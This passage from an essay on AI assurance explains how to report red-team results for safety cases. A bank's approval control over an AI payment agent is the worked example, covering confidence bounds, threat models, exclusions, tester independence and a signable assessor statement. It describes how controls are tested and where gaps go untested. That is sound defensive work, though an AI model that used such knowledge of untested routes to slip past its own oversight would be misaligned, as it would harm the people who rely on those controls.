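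Putting numbers on a whole safety case is also difficult. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated that 95% confidence in a fragment with seven elements would require 99.3% confidence in each element. They warn that confidence in a complete case could easily fall close to zero by this method. A safety case is probably more useful for finding the weakest step in an argument than for calculating an overall probability.

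### Kaur's template and what it leaves out

A red-team result can't support any step in such an argument if the report omits the necessary details. Kaur proposes a 22-field template that a developer fills in for each model and each kind of harm before using a clean result in a safety case. The developer already has most of this information, but in Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI models, only one result came with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

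One field states the strongest claim the test is large enough to support. If a developer runs 520 prompts without a failure but is concerned about a harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses, it should report only the upper confidence bound on the failure rate. "We observed no harmful outputs" is also true, but readers will take it to mean more than the test supports.

Suppose the bank hires five teams to attack its human-approval control one after another, and none gets any money out. The fields in Kaur's template are mainly statistical, and a report on a control needs several others. In the table, the first five items come from the template and the other eight are additions.

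| Item | Entry in the bank's report | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | A fraudster with no login and three weeks will probably fail to get a payment past the approval rule | Readers think the test covered every kind of fraud |
| Threat model | Two people who can send invoices and emails and phone staff, and who want money in an account abroad | Readers assume that the test covered dishonest employees |
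| Unit of trial | One campaign by one team, with no information passed to the next | The 140 forged invoices look like 140 independent trials |
| Counts | Five campaigns, no breaches; 62 of the 140 invoices reached an approver, at least six in each campaign | The filter may have blocked every invoice, so that nobody tested the approvers |
| Positive control | On a copy of the system with the bank's old rule, four of the five teams got money out | Nobody knows whether these teams could find a gap that exists |
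| System version | Payment software 4.2, the agent's model and instructions on 3 August, and nine named approvers | The bank can't tell which later changes matter |
| Access given | The approvers' work schedule and the written approval rule | Readers can't tell whether the teams knew more or less than a criminal would |
| Hours and skill | Two specialists for 15 working days per campaign, all experienced in testing for invoice fraud | Three days' work by beginners looks the same as three weeks' work by experts |
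| Scoring method | An outside accountant checks the teams' bank accounts until ten days after each campaign | A payment approved on Friday and sent on Monday may not count |
| Exclusions | No bribery or threats, and no use of a real supplier's email account | An untested route looks like a secure one |
| Repairs and retests | The bank changed nothing between the first campaign and the last | The five results may describe five different controls |
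| Independence | Five outside firms with no role in designing the control, each paid a fixed fee plus a bonus for a breach | Readers can't tell whether the testers wanted to find anything |
| Expiry | A new software version, model, set of instructions, limit or approval screen; three new approvers; or 13 May 2027 | The bank goes on quoting the result for years |

These entries also show two weaknesses in the bank's test. All five teams faced the same nine approvers, so the campaigns weren't fully independent. If the least careful approver was on leave for most of the autumn, all five results are too favourable. The positive control is only partly relevant, because it shows that the teams could find a gap in the rule, but not that they could write an invoice good enough to fool a careless approver.

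### Instructions, access and the testers' role in repairs

The report should include the instructions the teams received. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the kind of harm named in a red team's instructions affected the results about as much as changing the AI model. It concludes that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing the instructions. If the bank told its teams to imitate existing suppliers, a clean result is weak evidence that the control would stop a fraudster who registers as a new supplier.

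Missing access should also affect the conclusion. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype rating scheme in which a system gets the lowest of four ratings if the assessors can't get enough access to judge any part of it. This stops an organisation from improving its rating by hiding its worst records. Similarly, if the accountant can't see one team's bank account, the bank's report should count four clean campaigns and one unknown.

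Opinions differ on whether the testers should help with repairs. Sinha and colleagues want the tested organisation to develop its repairs together with the red team, which understands the attack best. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), which is about red-teaming company strategy, recommends that the red team have no advisory role in implementation and report directly to a board committee. The bank could ask the team that broke in to explain its attack and comment on the repair, and then hire another team for the retest. The report would need to name both teams.

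The bank can't safely publish the full report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that the board and sometimes the regulator should receive the full report, while outsiders should get a standard summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach similar conclusions.

### The statement an assessor may sign

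After the five clean campaigns, an independent assessor who has checked every entry in the table could sign this:

> Between 3 August and 13 November 2026, five outside teams each spent three weeks trying to get a payment past the bank's £10,000 approval rule and into an account they controlled. They had no login and used forged invoices, emails and phone calls. No team succeeded. If the campaigns were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another such campaign would succeed is 45%. The teams did not try bribery, threats or using a real supplier's email account. This statement applies to version 4.2 of the payment software, the agent's model and instructions as of 3 August, and the nine approvers named in the report. It lapses on 13 May 2027, or earlier if any change listed in the report occurs.

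The directors may find this disappointing, since they have paid £150,000 in fees, at £1,000 a day for each specialist. The result is still informative, because if half of all such teams could beat the control, there would be only about a 3% chance that five in a row would fail.

The bank's marketing department would probably prefer a shorter statement. Here are three that would go too far.

To claim that "the approval control operated effectively from August to November", the bank needs more evidence than the red-team test, which covered 62 forged invoices but not the genuine payments. The bank also needs a complete check of a log that nobody could alter, and an auditor should repeat a random sample of the approvers' checks.

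**"A fraudster is unlikely to get past our approvers."** The evidence doesn't support "unlikely", because the chance could be as high as 45%. The bank would need 14 clean campaigns to bring that bound below 20%, which would cost £420,000 at £30,000 each. It could more cheaply send 59 different forged invoices to randomly chosen approvers on random days. If the approvers rejected them all, the bank could say that a typical forged invoice has less than a 5% chance of approval, but it couldn't claim the same limit for a fraudster who learns from each rejection. The statement also covers fraudsters who bribe an approver, so the bank would also need a test in which an approver cooperates with the fraudster.

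**"Our controls keep fraud losses below £100,000 a year."** Suppose the bank faces 20 fraud attempts a year like those in the test, and each success costs £60,000. At the upper bound of 45% for the success rate, nine would succeed and the bank would lose £540,000. To bring this worst case below £100,000, the bank would need 35 clean campaigns, as well as incident records showing that 20 attempts and £60,000 are realistic. It would also have to test its other controls against smaller frauds, because a £9,000 invoice does not go to an approver.
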